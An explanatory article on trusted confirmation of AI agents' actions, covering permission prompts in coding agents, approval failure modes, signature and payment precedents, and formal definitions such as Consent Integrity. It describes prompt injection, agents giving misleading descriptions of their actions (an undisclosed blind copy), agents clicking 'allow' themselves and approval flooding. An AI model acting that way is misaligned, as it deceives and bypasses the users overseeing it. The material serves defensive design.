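# Trusted confirmation of AI agent actions: showing the real action, executing only what was approved, and the limits of inspectable commands

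## What happens when an AI agent asks for permission?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools on a user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also edit files, run programs, send email or make payments, and it chooses its steps as it works. Some of those steps are hard to undo, so most agent products can stop before one and ask a person to allow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a runtime permission request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of runtime approval.

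Coding agents are the easiest case to follow because their makers document them closely and they work on a programmer's own machine with much of that programmer's authority. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### One request, from instruction to result

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on a computer by itself. The program around it, called the harness, passes on the model's requests, applies the permission rules and shows the permission prompts to the user.

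Suppose a programmer types "run tests and summarize failures", the example that Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, follows through OpenAI's software. Before the model sees that sentence, the harness puts a good deal of other text in front of it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the parts: general instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, a description of the permissions in force, and the current folder. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do one thing. Simplified, a tool call for the test run might look like this:

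```
{
  "name": "Bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "npm test",
    "description": "Run the test suite"
  }
}
```

"Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands, which are instructions programmers type to operate a computer. The command `npm test` starts the project's tests. Nothing has run yet. The harness has only received a piece of data, and its code determines what happens next.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness checks each call against "deny" rules, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if a narrower rule allows it. Read-only commands on a built-in list, such as `ls` for listing a folder, normally run without a prompt. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so a user's instruction to "never push to the main branch" influences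 what the model tries but doesn't change what Claude Code permits.

Codex adds a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. In the standard setup that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes, Codex can run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it asks when a command needs the network or an edit would fall outside the folder. The same test command can therefore trigger a prompt in one product and run without one in another.

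If the rules require approval, the person sees a confirmation prompt. For `npm test`, Claude Code shows the title "Bash command", the line "Run the test suite", the command itself and a note that it requires approval. The person can answer yes, answer yes and not be asked again for commands of the form `npm test *`, switch to an automatic mode, or answer no. The Codex prompt that Chen reproduces is a single question about whether to allow "me" to run `pnpm test` for this workspace, with similar answers.

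In Chen's simplified account, the harness sends an approval request to the program that draws the window, and the whole turn pauses until "allow" or "deny" comes back. The reply is a single word, so what it permits depends entirely on which pending call the harness matches it to. After "allow", the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text it has gathered so far, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, which in Chen's example reports that three tests ran and all passed. If the person refuses without comment, Claude Code stops the turn. If they add a comment, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the work continues.

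Fewer people see these prompts than a year ago. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user. In manual mode, Claude Code still prompts the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access, and a user's own "ask" rules force a prompt in either mode. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default and offers an automatic reviewer as an option. A human or model reviewer can judge an action only from the information provided with the request.

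### The action and the narration

The tool call above has two important lines, both written by the model. The first is the command, which the harness will pass to the shell exactly as written. The second is the description, the agent's own account of what it is about to do, which has no effect on what runs. A package file that Anthropic published in February 2026 makes the same separation, with a required field for the command and an optional one for the description. Nothing in that format ensures that the description is true. Under the file's guidance, the model should state plainly what the command does and avoid words like "complex" or "risk". This is sensible for short labels, but it also means that a person should not expect the label to include a warning.

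*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) argues that people who approve agent actions are approving a summary that the agent wrote. That is too strong for the two prompts described here, which also display the command. But the description is in plain English, and it is much easier to read than any command longer than `npm test`. How closely people read either is a separate question, on which there is now some evidence. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were much less sure about what agents did behind the scenes.

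One reason to distrust an agent's narration is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from the user. That material includes web pages, other people's code and the output of tools, all of which reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. The formats that model makers use label each stretch of text with a role, but Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have, which is a matter of degree. Weng judges that training models to resist injected instructions makes them less susceptible but not immune, and OpenAI warns users that injection can lead Codex to follow untrusted instructions.

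Once hostile text steers the model, it steers both the command and the model's description of it, so the description is not an independent check on the action. According to Weng, a tampered tool or a model corrupted before the user installed it leads to the same problem.

A description can also mislead without any attack, because the model made an ordinary mistake. An agent trying to undo its last change to a project might propose `git reset --hard HEAD~1` with the description "Undo the last commit". The command does that, but it also discards any edits to the project's tracked files that the programmer had not yet committed. A model that overlooked this effect when choosing the command is unlikely to mention it when describing the command. A programmer who knows git might catch the problem by reading the command, but the description gives no sign of it.

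In 2025, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx reported that the text of approval dialogs could be made misleading, and called this "Lies-in-the-Loop". According to Weng, the vendors they told considered the problem outside their threat models.

### Where an approval can fail

A misleading description is only one way an approval can go wrong. Kodathala and colleagues group the failures by whether they occur in what the person is shown, what the person's device signs, or what the system executes afterwards. Most products today don't sign anything, so for them the second category is better described as what the system records as approved.

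In their example for the display, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, now under someone else's control, addresses the email correctly but adds a blind copy to an outside address. It then describes the email accurately, except that it leaves out the blind copy. If the permission prompt shows only that description, the user sees nothing to object to, even though the outside address is in plain text in the tool call that the harness is holding.

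An approval can be recorded too broadly even when the display is perfect. A person approves one payment and ticks "allow similar", and the agent later uses that permission to pay somebody else. In coding agents, answering "yes, and don't ask again" creates a standing grant, an approval that covers later actions matching a pattern. Codex matches the beginning of a command, so the example rule for `gh pr view` in OpenAI's *Rules* covers every command that starts with those three words. Codex may also propose such a rule, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. In Claude Code, a saved rule for `npm test *` applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project, though Anthropic states that Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

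How much a grant permits depends on the command. A grant for `npm test` at least covers a named task. `python` can run any program, so permission for every command beginning with `python` is close to permission for anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had granted this permission. Presumably most of them were tired of being prompted about one particular script and did not mean to approve every program the agent might write.

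An action can also change between approval and execution. For example, a person may be asked to approve a payment of 10 to a certain account. While the request is waiting, the system keeps the payment details in a file or a database. If something with access to that store changes the account number after the person has seen the request, the system resumes, finds the payment approved, and pays the wrong party, even though the prompt was accurate and the person meant to approve only the original payment. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced this kind of substitution in released frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents.

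Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. An accurate prompt doesn't stop a payment from changing after approval, and a system that executes exactly what the person approved will still send the blind copy. Formal definitions of trustworthy confirmation therefore set separate conditions for the display and the execution.

### Canonical form, digest and signature

Before running an action, a program has to check that it matches the one the person approved. A character-by-character comparison can fail because the same action can be written in different ways. For example, one program might write a payment of 10 to Ana as `{"to": "Ana", "amount": 10}` and another as `{"amount":10,"to":"Ana"}`. A canonical form is a single standard way of writing an action, so that equal actions give identical bytes. With the rule "fields in alphabetical order, no spaces", both versions of the payment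 become the second one. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, RFC 8785, after making the values consistent, for instance by putting email addresses in lower case. The form must also keep every detail that matters. If it dropped the blind-copy field, the approved email and a version doctored to blind-copy someone else would come out identical.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the canonical form. A toy version could add up the alphabet positions of the letters in the payee's name, then add the amount. Ana gives 1 + 14 + 1 = 16, and a payment of 10 brings the total to 26. If someone raises the payment to 15, the digest becomes 31, and a program that stored 26 at the time of approval can refuse to go ahead. This toy is easy to cheat because a payment of 9 to Bo also gives 26 (2 + 15 + 9). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns an input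 of any length into 256 bits. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 result. Weng's prototype ties each approval to the digest of the exact action and refuses to run anything with a different digest.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the action. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which lets others check signatures but not make them. In a toy example based on the RSA method, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the digest 26, the signer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 5. Anyone can then check the signature by cubing 5 to get 125 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 26, the digest of the payment to Ana. The check fails for the altered payment, whose digest is 31. Anybody could work out the private key from a public key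 this small, but real keys are long enough to make that infeasible.

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the private key belongs to a passkey on the user's phone, a credential that many websites accept instead of a password. The agent cannot reach the phone, so it cannot produce the signature. A plain digest is enough when one trusted program both stores the approval and runs the action, but a signature also lets someone else, such as a bank or an auditor, check the approval later.

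Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey signs the data it receives without displaying it, so the person sees only what the page shows. Someone who approves the email to the boss based on the agent's description produces a valid signature that also covers the blind copy, even if the description didn't mention it.

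## How did digital signatures, banks and crypto wallets deal with the same problem?

Long before there were AI agents, people could put valid signatures on things they had not properly seen. The problem became a practical one in the 1990s, when governments and companies began to replace signed paper with signed files. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", usually shortened to WYSIWYS. Banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets later faced the same requirement, and research on agent approval borrows from all three fields.

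### One signed file, two statements

Nobody can literally meet the requirement that "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits of an electronic document, only one of their possible representations. The bits go to a display program, which turns them into text and images, and to a signing device, which computes the signature. A well-designed system can ensure that both receive the same bits, but it is harder to ensure that the signer and whoever later checks the signature interpret the display the same way.

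*Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) showed how easily a signed document can display different text while its signature stays valid. One example was a Microsoft Word file containing a line of testimony. The line included a field, an instruction that Word evaluates when it displays the file. Before the 16th of the month, the line read "I did not have", and from the 16th it read "I did have". The file's bytes didn't change, so its digest stayed the same and the signature was valid for both statements.

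Lioy and colleagues' definition makes the failure precise. Write $F_S$ for everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a display, and $F_V$ for the same process on the verifier's computer. The requirement is then

$$F_S(doc) \equiv F_V(doc)$$

where $\equiv$ means "has the same meaning", and it must hold at any time after signing and on any system. The two displays need not look identical. An order sent by fax is still a good order if the copy is grainy but complete and unambiguous. The testimony fails because the display on the 10th and the display on the 20th contradict each other.

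Someone other than the signer can gain from such a file. In another of Kain and colleagues' scenarios, an employee submits an expense form that shows modest figures to the manager who signs it and larger ones to the clerk who issues the check. In a third, a student hands in homework before the deadline and receives a signed timestamp, but the file fetches its text from a website that the student keeps editing until grading starts. In every case the display depends on something outside the signed bytes, which they say can be the time, the viewer's computer, the viewer's actions or the contents of another file.

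They then tried their documents on signing products of the time. General-purpose tools such as PGP, which sign any file regardless of format, accepted the Word, Excel and PDF documents. Assured Office, which was built into Microsoft's programs, accepted the Word and Excel files. Some of those files changed when opened, after the product had already checked the signature. Adobe Acrobat's "invisible" signatures resisted the attacks well, and ApproveIt blocked the changing fields but not macros, which are small programs stored inside a document. The experiments stopped the university from deploying a signing system that Kain and colleagues call fatally flawed.

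Kain and colleagues discuss remedies that mostly limit what a display can depend on. A document format can exclude changing content, which Austrian law already required for electronic signatures. A signing tool can refuse documents whose appearance might change. Someone can also sign the viewing program along with the document, although Kain and colleagues doubted that signing every hidden influence on the display was feasible. They also wondered whether people would accept documents with no active content in their daily work. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) describes a later method that shows how restrictive a strict solution can be. It applies directly only to text in traditional ASCII characters, and anything with richer formatting needs a specially defined layout language.

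### A channel that other software cannot imitate

Even an unambiguous document doesn't protect the signer if malicious software controls the screen. Josang and Alfayyadh argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to verify that nothing has tampered with it.

Operating-system designers had already dealt with a narrower version of this problem at login. A program can display a convincing copy of the login screen and collect the passwords people type into it. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for rating secure computer systems, therefore defined a trusted path through which a person at a terminal communicates directly with the trusted computing base, the part of the system that enforces security. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate this path, and untrusted software cannot imitate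 it.

The criteria rank systems in classes and require a trusted path for login from class B2 upward. Only the user may start it. In class B3, the path must also be available for other sensitive steps, such as changing a user's security level, and must be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". A familiar example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows. Ordinary programs cannot intercept it, so a person who presses it before entering a password can expect the real login screen.

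Approving an action depends more on the channel between the person and the computer than logging in does. The channel has to show the person an accurate description of the action and return their real answer, so a program can defeat it by either changing the description or pressing the "allow" button itself. On an ordinary PC, the operating system handles both the screen and the keyboard, so an attacker who controls it can do both.

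Weng draws on a 2012 design by Zhou, Gligor, Newsome and McCune for ordinary x86 PCs. The design places a hypervisor, a thin layer of software, between the operating system and the devices, so that a trusted program can use the keyboard and screen without going through the operating system. It relies on hardware support for virtualization, and the user confirms with a simple hand-held device that this direct path is in place. A message on the PC's own screen could not confirm this, because malware could draw the same message. Since the user needs a second device anyway, it is simpler to put the display and the button on that device, as hardware wallets do.

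### Payments: a code for one amount and one payee

European payment law requires both the display and the link to execution. For many electronic payments, customers must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This process, called strong customer authentication, establishes who is paying but not what they are paying for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking for remote payments, on the ground that they carry a higher risk of fraud.

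Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and the provider may accept it only for those. Any change to either one invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage, from generating the code to using it.

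Suppose a customer orders a payment of 10 to Ana from a laptop that carries malware. The malware might change the order to 500 for Bo before it reaches the bank. The bank's app then shows 500 and Bo on the customer's phone, and the customer can refuse, but the changed payment still goes through if the customer approves it without reading. If the malware instead waits until the customer has authenticated the payment to Ana, then tries to use the authentication code to pay Bo, the bank rejects the payment because the code doesn't match.

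The rule is harder to apply to long lists of payments. A company might pay several hundred salaries at once, and Article 5 ties the code for such a batch to the total amount and the specified payees. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the provider must link the code to every payee, but the payer need only be able to check the list if they wish to. A payer can therefore authorize hundreds of payments without reading any of the names, and the code will still block a change to any of them. An approval prompt for an agent's long script involves the same compromise.

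### Wallets: an accurate screen that nobody can read

Cryptocurrency has no bank to check a code or reverse a mistake. Whoever holds the private key can spend the money, so a hardware wallet keeps the key inside a small device with its own screen. A computer prepares the transaction and sends it to the device, which signs only after the person confirms there. Weng stresses that the transaction details travel directly from a secure chip to the screen, without passing through software that malware could alter.

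Yet the trusted screen has to show something a person can understand. On Ethereum, a blockchain where transactions can call small programs known as smart contracts, it often doesn't. A transfer of 10 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, calls the transfer function in the token's contract. The data for that call starts with `a9059cbb`, which selects the function, and continues with the recipient's address. It ends in `989680`, which is 10,000,000 in base 16, because the contract counts in millionths of a token. A wallet that cannot interpret the data can show only the raw characters or a digest of them, which are accurate but which almost nobody can use. Approving a transaction on that basis is called blind signing.

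Clear signing replaces the characters with a line such as "Send 10 USDC" and the recipient. To produce that line, the wallet relies on a descriptor, a file that accompanies the contract and specifies what each function does and how to format its inputs. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, introduced the approach in 2023 and later formalized the descriptor format as a standard, ERC-7730. On May 12, 2026, a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a broader open standard, which *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents as a way to end blind signing.

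According to Ledger's documentation, clear signing never modifies the transaction and only adds a display layer, which the device verifies. The signature therefore covers the transaction, not the words on the screen. If a descriptor mislabels a field, a person can read a false description on a genuine device and still produce a valid signature. A second standard, ERC-8176, is meant to address this. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* describes a system in which anyone can submit a descriptor, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which sources to trust.

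Descriptors are stored outside the blockchain, so they also work for existing contracts, but someone has to write them. The research firm Four Pillars notes that coverage depends on voluntary participation and that the standard does not itself guarantee safety. A user could still approve an accurately described payment to a thief.

### The Bybit theft

On or about February 21, 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit said at the time that it was transferring funds between two of its wallets, and that the attackers had masked the signing interface so that it displayed the correct address while the transaction changed the logic of the contract that controlled the funds.

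The signatures were valid, and the blockchain executed the transaction they covered, but the display had shown the signers false information. The wallet required signatures from several people, but additional signers offer little protection if they all rely on the same false screen. *Ethereum Launches Clear Signing to Replace Unreadable Transaction Prompts*, from the news site index.vn, reports that Bybit's chief executive could not fully verify the transaction details before signing. Bruikman lists the theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to.

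A device that decoded the transaction independently could have shown that the transaction altered a contract, which would have looked odd in a routine transfer. This would have worked only if the device had a correct descriptor for that operation and the signers trusted its screen over the computer's.

### What carries over to agents

Much of this transfers directly to agent approvals, and Kodathala and colleagues match the older mechanisms to new ones. The code tied to the amount and payee becomes a signature tied to the digest of the whole action. The authenticator's transaction display becomes a prompt that trusted software generates from the action, using none of the agent's text. The approval expires and works only once, like a one-time code.

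The amount-and-payee rule is harder to apply to AI agents. Lawmakers could name the two facts that matter most about a payment, but an agent's tool call might send an email, delete a folder or change a server's settings, and each has different details that could do harm. For an email, one such detail is a blind-copied recipient, which a display of only the amount and payee would omit. Kodathala and colleagues built a version of their system that displays only those two payment fields while still binding every argument, to measure the effect of leaving the other details off the display.

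Weng names two more basic differences. One is that the component that describes the action may itself be the adversary. With a hardware wallet, an attacker may control the computer, but the trusted device displays the transaction. Weng proposes that trusted code outside the agent observe the real action and write the confirmation prompt from what it observes. This code would show the agent's own description only as text labeled untrusted.

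This contrast is less sharp than Weng makes it. Bybit's signers also read a description from a compromised source, and the dishonest employee in Kain and colleagues' example designed the form that the manager saw. The newer problem seems to be that the agent also chooses the action. A bank customer knows before looking at the phone that it should show 10 and Ana. One banking proposal has the customer type the payment directly into the trusted device, which leaves nothing to compare. Someone who asks an agent to "run tests and summarize failures" has no particular command in mind, so they have to judge the agent's choice as well as check that the command arrived intact.

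Weng's other difference is that a wallet's transaction needs only light decoding to be understood, whereas code that watches an agent from outside may detect only low-level events, such as a program starting, a file being opened for writing, or a connection to a numeric network address. The same events could be part of a backup or a theft, and the agent may also have encoded the command to hide its purpose. Someone has to translate such events into terms a person can judge, without relying on the agent's account of them.

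This translation seems to have a counterpart in classical WYSIWYS, although Weng holds that it has none because the signed object there is already the meaningful one. The Word file and the Ethereum transfer both needed interpretation and could mislead. But a smart contract has a fixed set of functions, which its developers can describe in advance. An agent with shell access can write a new program for every request, so no registry can hold descriptions of its programs in advance.

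## What must a trustworthy confirmation guarantee?

Two papers from 2026 define what a confirmation prompt must get right for any program an agent might run, even if nobody can describe those programs in advance. Weng defines this property for coding agents and calls it Consent Integrity. Kodathala and colleagues give seven properties and a formal definition for when an approval counts as a second factor, like the phone code that backs up a password.

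### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng's definition depends on a mediator, meaning trusted code outside the agent through which every consequential action must pass. Write $A$ for such an action and $R(A)$ for what the mediator shows the person. A system provides Consent Integrity if the following holds for every $A$:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes $R(A)$ from $A$ itself, not from the agent's narration.
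2. Faithfulness: $R(A)$ includes the security-relevant facts about $A$, even if the command disguises them.
3. Trusted path: the person sees $R(A)$ and answers over a channel that the agent can neither draw on, cover nor answer.
4. Bind-to-execution: no other action $A' \neq A$ runs under the approval given for $R(A)$.

The security-relevant facts are whether an action sends data over the network and where it sends it, runs code fetched from the network, reads credentials, destroys anything irreversibly, gains higher privileges, or writes outside the trusted workspace.

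Truthful rendering concerns where the text comes from, rather than what it contains, which is a matter of faithfulness. If an honest agent writes a complete and accurate description, a phone the agent can't access displays it, and the approval releases only that action, the system lacks only truthful rendering. The confirmation is reliable only while the agent stays honest and accurate.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem for browser agents in *The Verifiable Action Card*. Let $\theta(a)$ be the true parameters of an action $a$, such as its recipient and amount. Current prompts compute the displayed description as $\sigma = f(\ell, m)$, where $\ell$ is a label from the web page and $m$ is text from the model. An attacker who influences both can make $\sigma$ look harmless whatever $\theta(a)$ is. In one of their examples, a button labeled "Save draft" transfers 5,000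 to a stranger, and a prompt based on the label asks the user to approve saving a draft. They propose $\sigma = g(\theta(a), I)$ instead, where $I$ is the instruction the user typed.

A hardware wallet used for blind signing lacks only faithfulness, since its screen shows the real transaction in a form the owner cannot interpret. With an encoded shell command, a mediator could likewise display every character correctly without revealing that the command downloads and runs a program.

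A website's own page that asks to share a user's files with another service lacks a trusted path. The page may describe the access correctly and grant exactly that access, but a browser agent that controls the mouse can click "allow" itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted on a page can make browser agents authorize access that was not mentioned in their task.

Finally, suppose a trusted phone app correctly displays a payment of 10 to Ana, but the system records only that the person approved "run 17". This confirmation lacks only bind-to-execution, so whatever payment run 17 contains when it resumes will go through.

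### Why faithfulness has to be weakened

No mediator can list the security-relevant facts of every command. Weng's standard example is an opaque compiled program, which the mediator can run but not read. A program can also contact a server and follow the instructions in the reply, which doesn't exist yet when the confirmation prompt appears.

More generally, no analyzer can always tell whether a program will ever send a file over the network. Take any calculation that sends nothing, and add an instruction to send a file once it finishes. An analyzer that was always right would then reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. The proof doesn't rule out an analyzer that sometimes reports that it can't tell.

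Weng builds the realistic version of the property around this possibility, starting from the failure a system should avoid, a silent approval bypass. This occurs when a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor flagged the action as uninspectable or high-risk. For example, someone might approve what looks like a formatting command, which then uploads their private keys. If the prompt had warned that the mediator could not determine the command's effects, the same approval might be unwise, but it would not be a silent bypass.

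Analyzer-relative Consent Integrity keeps truthful rendering, the trusted path and bind-to-execution unchanged, but replaces faithfulness with two requirements defined relative to a given analyzer $D$. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact that $D$ can soundly extract. If $D$ cannot classify an action, the mediator must present it as uninspectable or high-risk. The target is zero silent approval bypasses.

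The weaker property guarantees that the person will know when the mediator doesn't understand a command, but not that they will learn what the command does. This is a substantial loss, because an analyzer that marks every command uninspectable would satisfy the definition. Its prompts would be useless, and people would presumably soon stop reading them. A figure for silent bypasses therefore means little without a second figure for how often the analyzer flags ordinary commands, and Weng measures both.

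An analyzer that is confident and wrong causes a different problem. Suppose $D$ recognizes a text editor but does not account for its ability to start other programs, and so classifies a harmful use of it as harmless. This satisfies the definition, because $D$ extracted every fact it could and did classify the action, but the action silently bypasses approval. The target of zero follows only if every "harmless" verdict is correct.

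Weng argues that gaps in decoding never cause silent approval, and attributes the prototype's remaining failures to a list of trusted tools whose commands can run without a prompt. But Weng also concedes that the analyzer could miss a capability it does not enumerate. Commands that run without a prompt do not meet the literal definition of a silent approval bypass, because nobody approved them. Weng calls the harmful ones silent passes.

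### Approval as a second factor

Kodathala and colleagues start from login security, where a second factor is valuable because a thief who has the first cannot reach it. If someone types both a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, the two together protect against the page's owner no better than one would. For an agent, the equivalent of what the thief can reach is the set $\mathrm{Reach}$, which contains everything the agent controls: its memory, its tools, the chat with the user, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there.

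They write $\Delta$ for the canonical form of a tool call together with details such as the user and the session. They call it an effect descriptor, but it records what the agent asked a tool to do, not everything that happens as a result. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found that an approved command can run unchanged and still have effects that its text doesn't mention.

Their seven properties are:

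1. Agent independence: nothing in $\mathrm{Reach}$ can read, forge, answer, cover or replay the approval.
2. Effect binding: an action runs under an approval only if its digest matches the approved digest, and the user's signature covers that digest.
3. Single use: each approval expires and causes at most one execution.
4. Trusted rendering: trusted code computes every part of the prompt from $\Delta$, except for one area labeled as the agent's untrusted explanation, and different actions never produce the same prompt.
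5. Non-repudiation: anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed this digest for this request.
6. Scope integrity: a standing grant covers only actions that match every approved argument, except for fields that the signed grant explicitly frees within a limit. The grant also has an expiry and a maximum number of uses.
7. Flood resistance: the system limits how many requests an agent can raise, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals.

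Agent independence depends on a factor's location, not its type. A passkey on the agent's own computer gives no independence, although the same passkey on a phone might. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study, in which two agents correctly distrusted a manipulative email but then tried to verify their owner by asking a chat account, which might itself have been compromised, to confirm its own identity.

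Non-repudiation means that an auditor can tell who created an approval. Kodathala and colleagues use a public and a private key between the phone and the gateway, their name for the mediator. If the phone and the gateway shared one secret key instead, the gateway could still check each approval, but it could also create approvals itself, so an auditor could not tell which of them had created one. In the paper's formal models, this change breaks only non-repudiation.

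Flood resistance seems to be rare in practice. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in seven of the agent frameworks they tested, and none of the seven limited the number of pending requests. In five frameworks, a single model turn raised 20 pending requests.

They combine independence and binding in the definition of an agent-independent effect factor. Put in symbols, with $U$ for an honest user, it requires that for every efficient adversary controlling $\mathrm{Reach}$,

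$$\Pr\big[\,\exists\,\Delta^{*}:\ \mathrm{Runs}(\Delta^{*}) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Approved}_U(\Delta^{*}) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Granted}_U(\Delta^{*})\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. In words, an attacker who has taken over the agent and everything it can reach has practically no chance of making an action run unless the user approved that very action or signed a grant that covers it. "Efficient" limits the attacker to feasible amounts of computation. "Negligible" is the cryptographer's term for a probability that shrinks extremely fast as keys get longer.

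Taken literally, this definition would forbid even the harmless calls that a gateway's policy allows without asking, so it has to be read as covering only the actions that the policy sends for approval. The word "consequential" in Weng's definition leaves the same choice open. Someone has to decide which actions need a prompt, and meeting either definition doesn't show that they decided well.

The formula also doesn't cover flooding. If an attacker keeps prompting the user until they give in at the twentieth prompt, $\mathrm{Approved}_U(\Delta^{*})$ is true and the attacker has succeeded without violating the definition, so flood resistance has to be a separate property.

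The accompanying test is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. Kodathala and colleagues call an approval single-factor if the agent can even read an accepted response. That makes sense for a one-time code, which works for anyone who has it, but not for a signature tied to one action and one use. In their own proofs, the agent sees every signature but cannot misuse it.

### How the two lists compare

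| Consent Integrity | Step-up approval (the seven properties) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | Trusted rendering | Little; both allow the agent's own text only if labeled untrusted |
| Faithfulness | Trusted rendering, in part | Faithfulness requires certain dangers to appear; trusted rendering requires different actions to look different |
| Trusted path | Agent independence | Independence also covers stealing, forging and replaying an approval |
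| Bind-to-execution | Effect binding and scope integrity | Effect binding adds a signature; scope integrity makes room for standing grants |
| No counterpart | Single use | A repeated action is not a different action |
| No counterpart | Non-repudiation | Consent Integrity requires no proof for outsiders |
| No counterpart | Flood resistance | Weng tries to reduce prompts through the design, not the definition |

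Weng's definition has a gap because it doesn't limit each approval to a single use. Bind-to-execution forbids any action $A' \neq A$, but a second payment of 10 to Ana is the same action as the first. A system could make the payment twice on one approval and still meet all four conditions, unless its description of the action included something unique to each request. Kodathala and colleagues include a test scenario in which an 80-dollar payment runs twice in this way.

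Weng's bind-to-execution condition rules out standing grants such as "Always allow", because they release later actions that differ from the one on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues are less strict and permit a standing grant if the user signs the grant's limits.

Faithfulness and trusted rendering are different requirements, and neither is enough alone. A prompt that showed only the SHA-256 digest of an action would satisfy trusted rendering, because trusted code computed the digest from the action and different actions have, for practical purposes, different digests, but approving it would still be blind signing. A prompt that read "sends a file to example.com" could meet Weng's faithfulness condition, but it would look the same for a press release and a payroll. A usable prompt has to name the danger and also show the details that distinguish one action from another. Kodathala and colleagues'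 prompt shows the arguments and their values, which is more than their definition requires.

### What both definitions assume

A perfect confirmation prompt for the email tool is of little use if the agent can send the message through its own connection to a mail server. Both papers assume that every consequential action passes through the mediator, an assumption called total mediation.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the authorization that governs it. A component that performs this check is called a reference monitor, a concept from Anderson's 1972 work. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so the agent must be isolated.

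Weng requires all shell commands, network traffic, file writes and tool calls to go through the mediator, and suggests enforcing this with operating-system sandboxes, but the prototype doesn't include them. Kodathala and colleagues exclude sandbox escapes from their threat model. Their gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials it uses to carry out actions, so an agent that reached the mail server directly would still need its own login. This gives less protection to files on the agent's own machine.

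*Stop Means Stop* (2026) raises the objection that guarantees of this kind are circular, because they assume that the gate enforces the rules in order to prove that it does. It responds by enforcing that assumption too. In one version, the operating system's kernel blocks every network connection from a tool's process except the one to the gate.

Developers can easily overestimate how complete such a barrier is. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' tool calls from inside the operating system's kernel. The paper's first version claimed that the system mediated all 123 paths from the agent to the computer. In a later test on real hardware, the system mediated 43 of the 59 paths listed, and the developer withdrew the claim.

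Both definitions also require a trustworthy mediator and display. Weng assumes the attacker controls neither the mediator nor the trusted path, and notes that the path is weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine. Irshad and colleagues built such a path by placing the prompt in the browser's own frame, where a web page cannot alter it, but they assume the operating system is sound.

Kodathala and colleagues assume that the gateway and the phone can be trusted. The page that requests the passkey signature must show the same action it submits for signing. Only the phone's owner may register the first passkey, because otherwise an agent could register one for a user who has none and then approve its own requests. In their formal analysis, dropping either requirement makes an attack possible.

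### Is it consent?

Neither definition requires the person to understand the prompt. Weng compares the mechanism to a hardware wallet, which guarantees that the display is accurate but not that the owner understands it. He leaves comprehension to a future study with human subjects. Kodathala and colleagues also had no human data. Their proofs assume that the person decides from the trusted part of the prompt, and their threat model excludes someone who knowingly approves a harmful action.

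It is reasonable to limit a technical guarantee to what software can enforce, and no mediator can make a person understand something. The lack of a user study is a weaker reason to leave comprehension out of the guarantee. It explains why comprehension wasn't measured, but not why a property named after consent need not require it.

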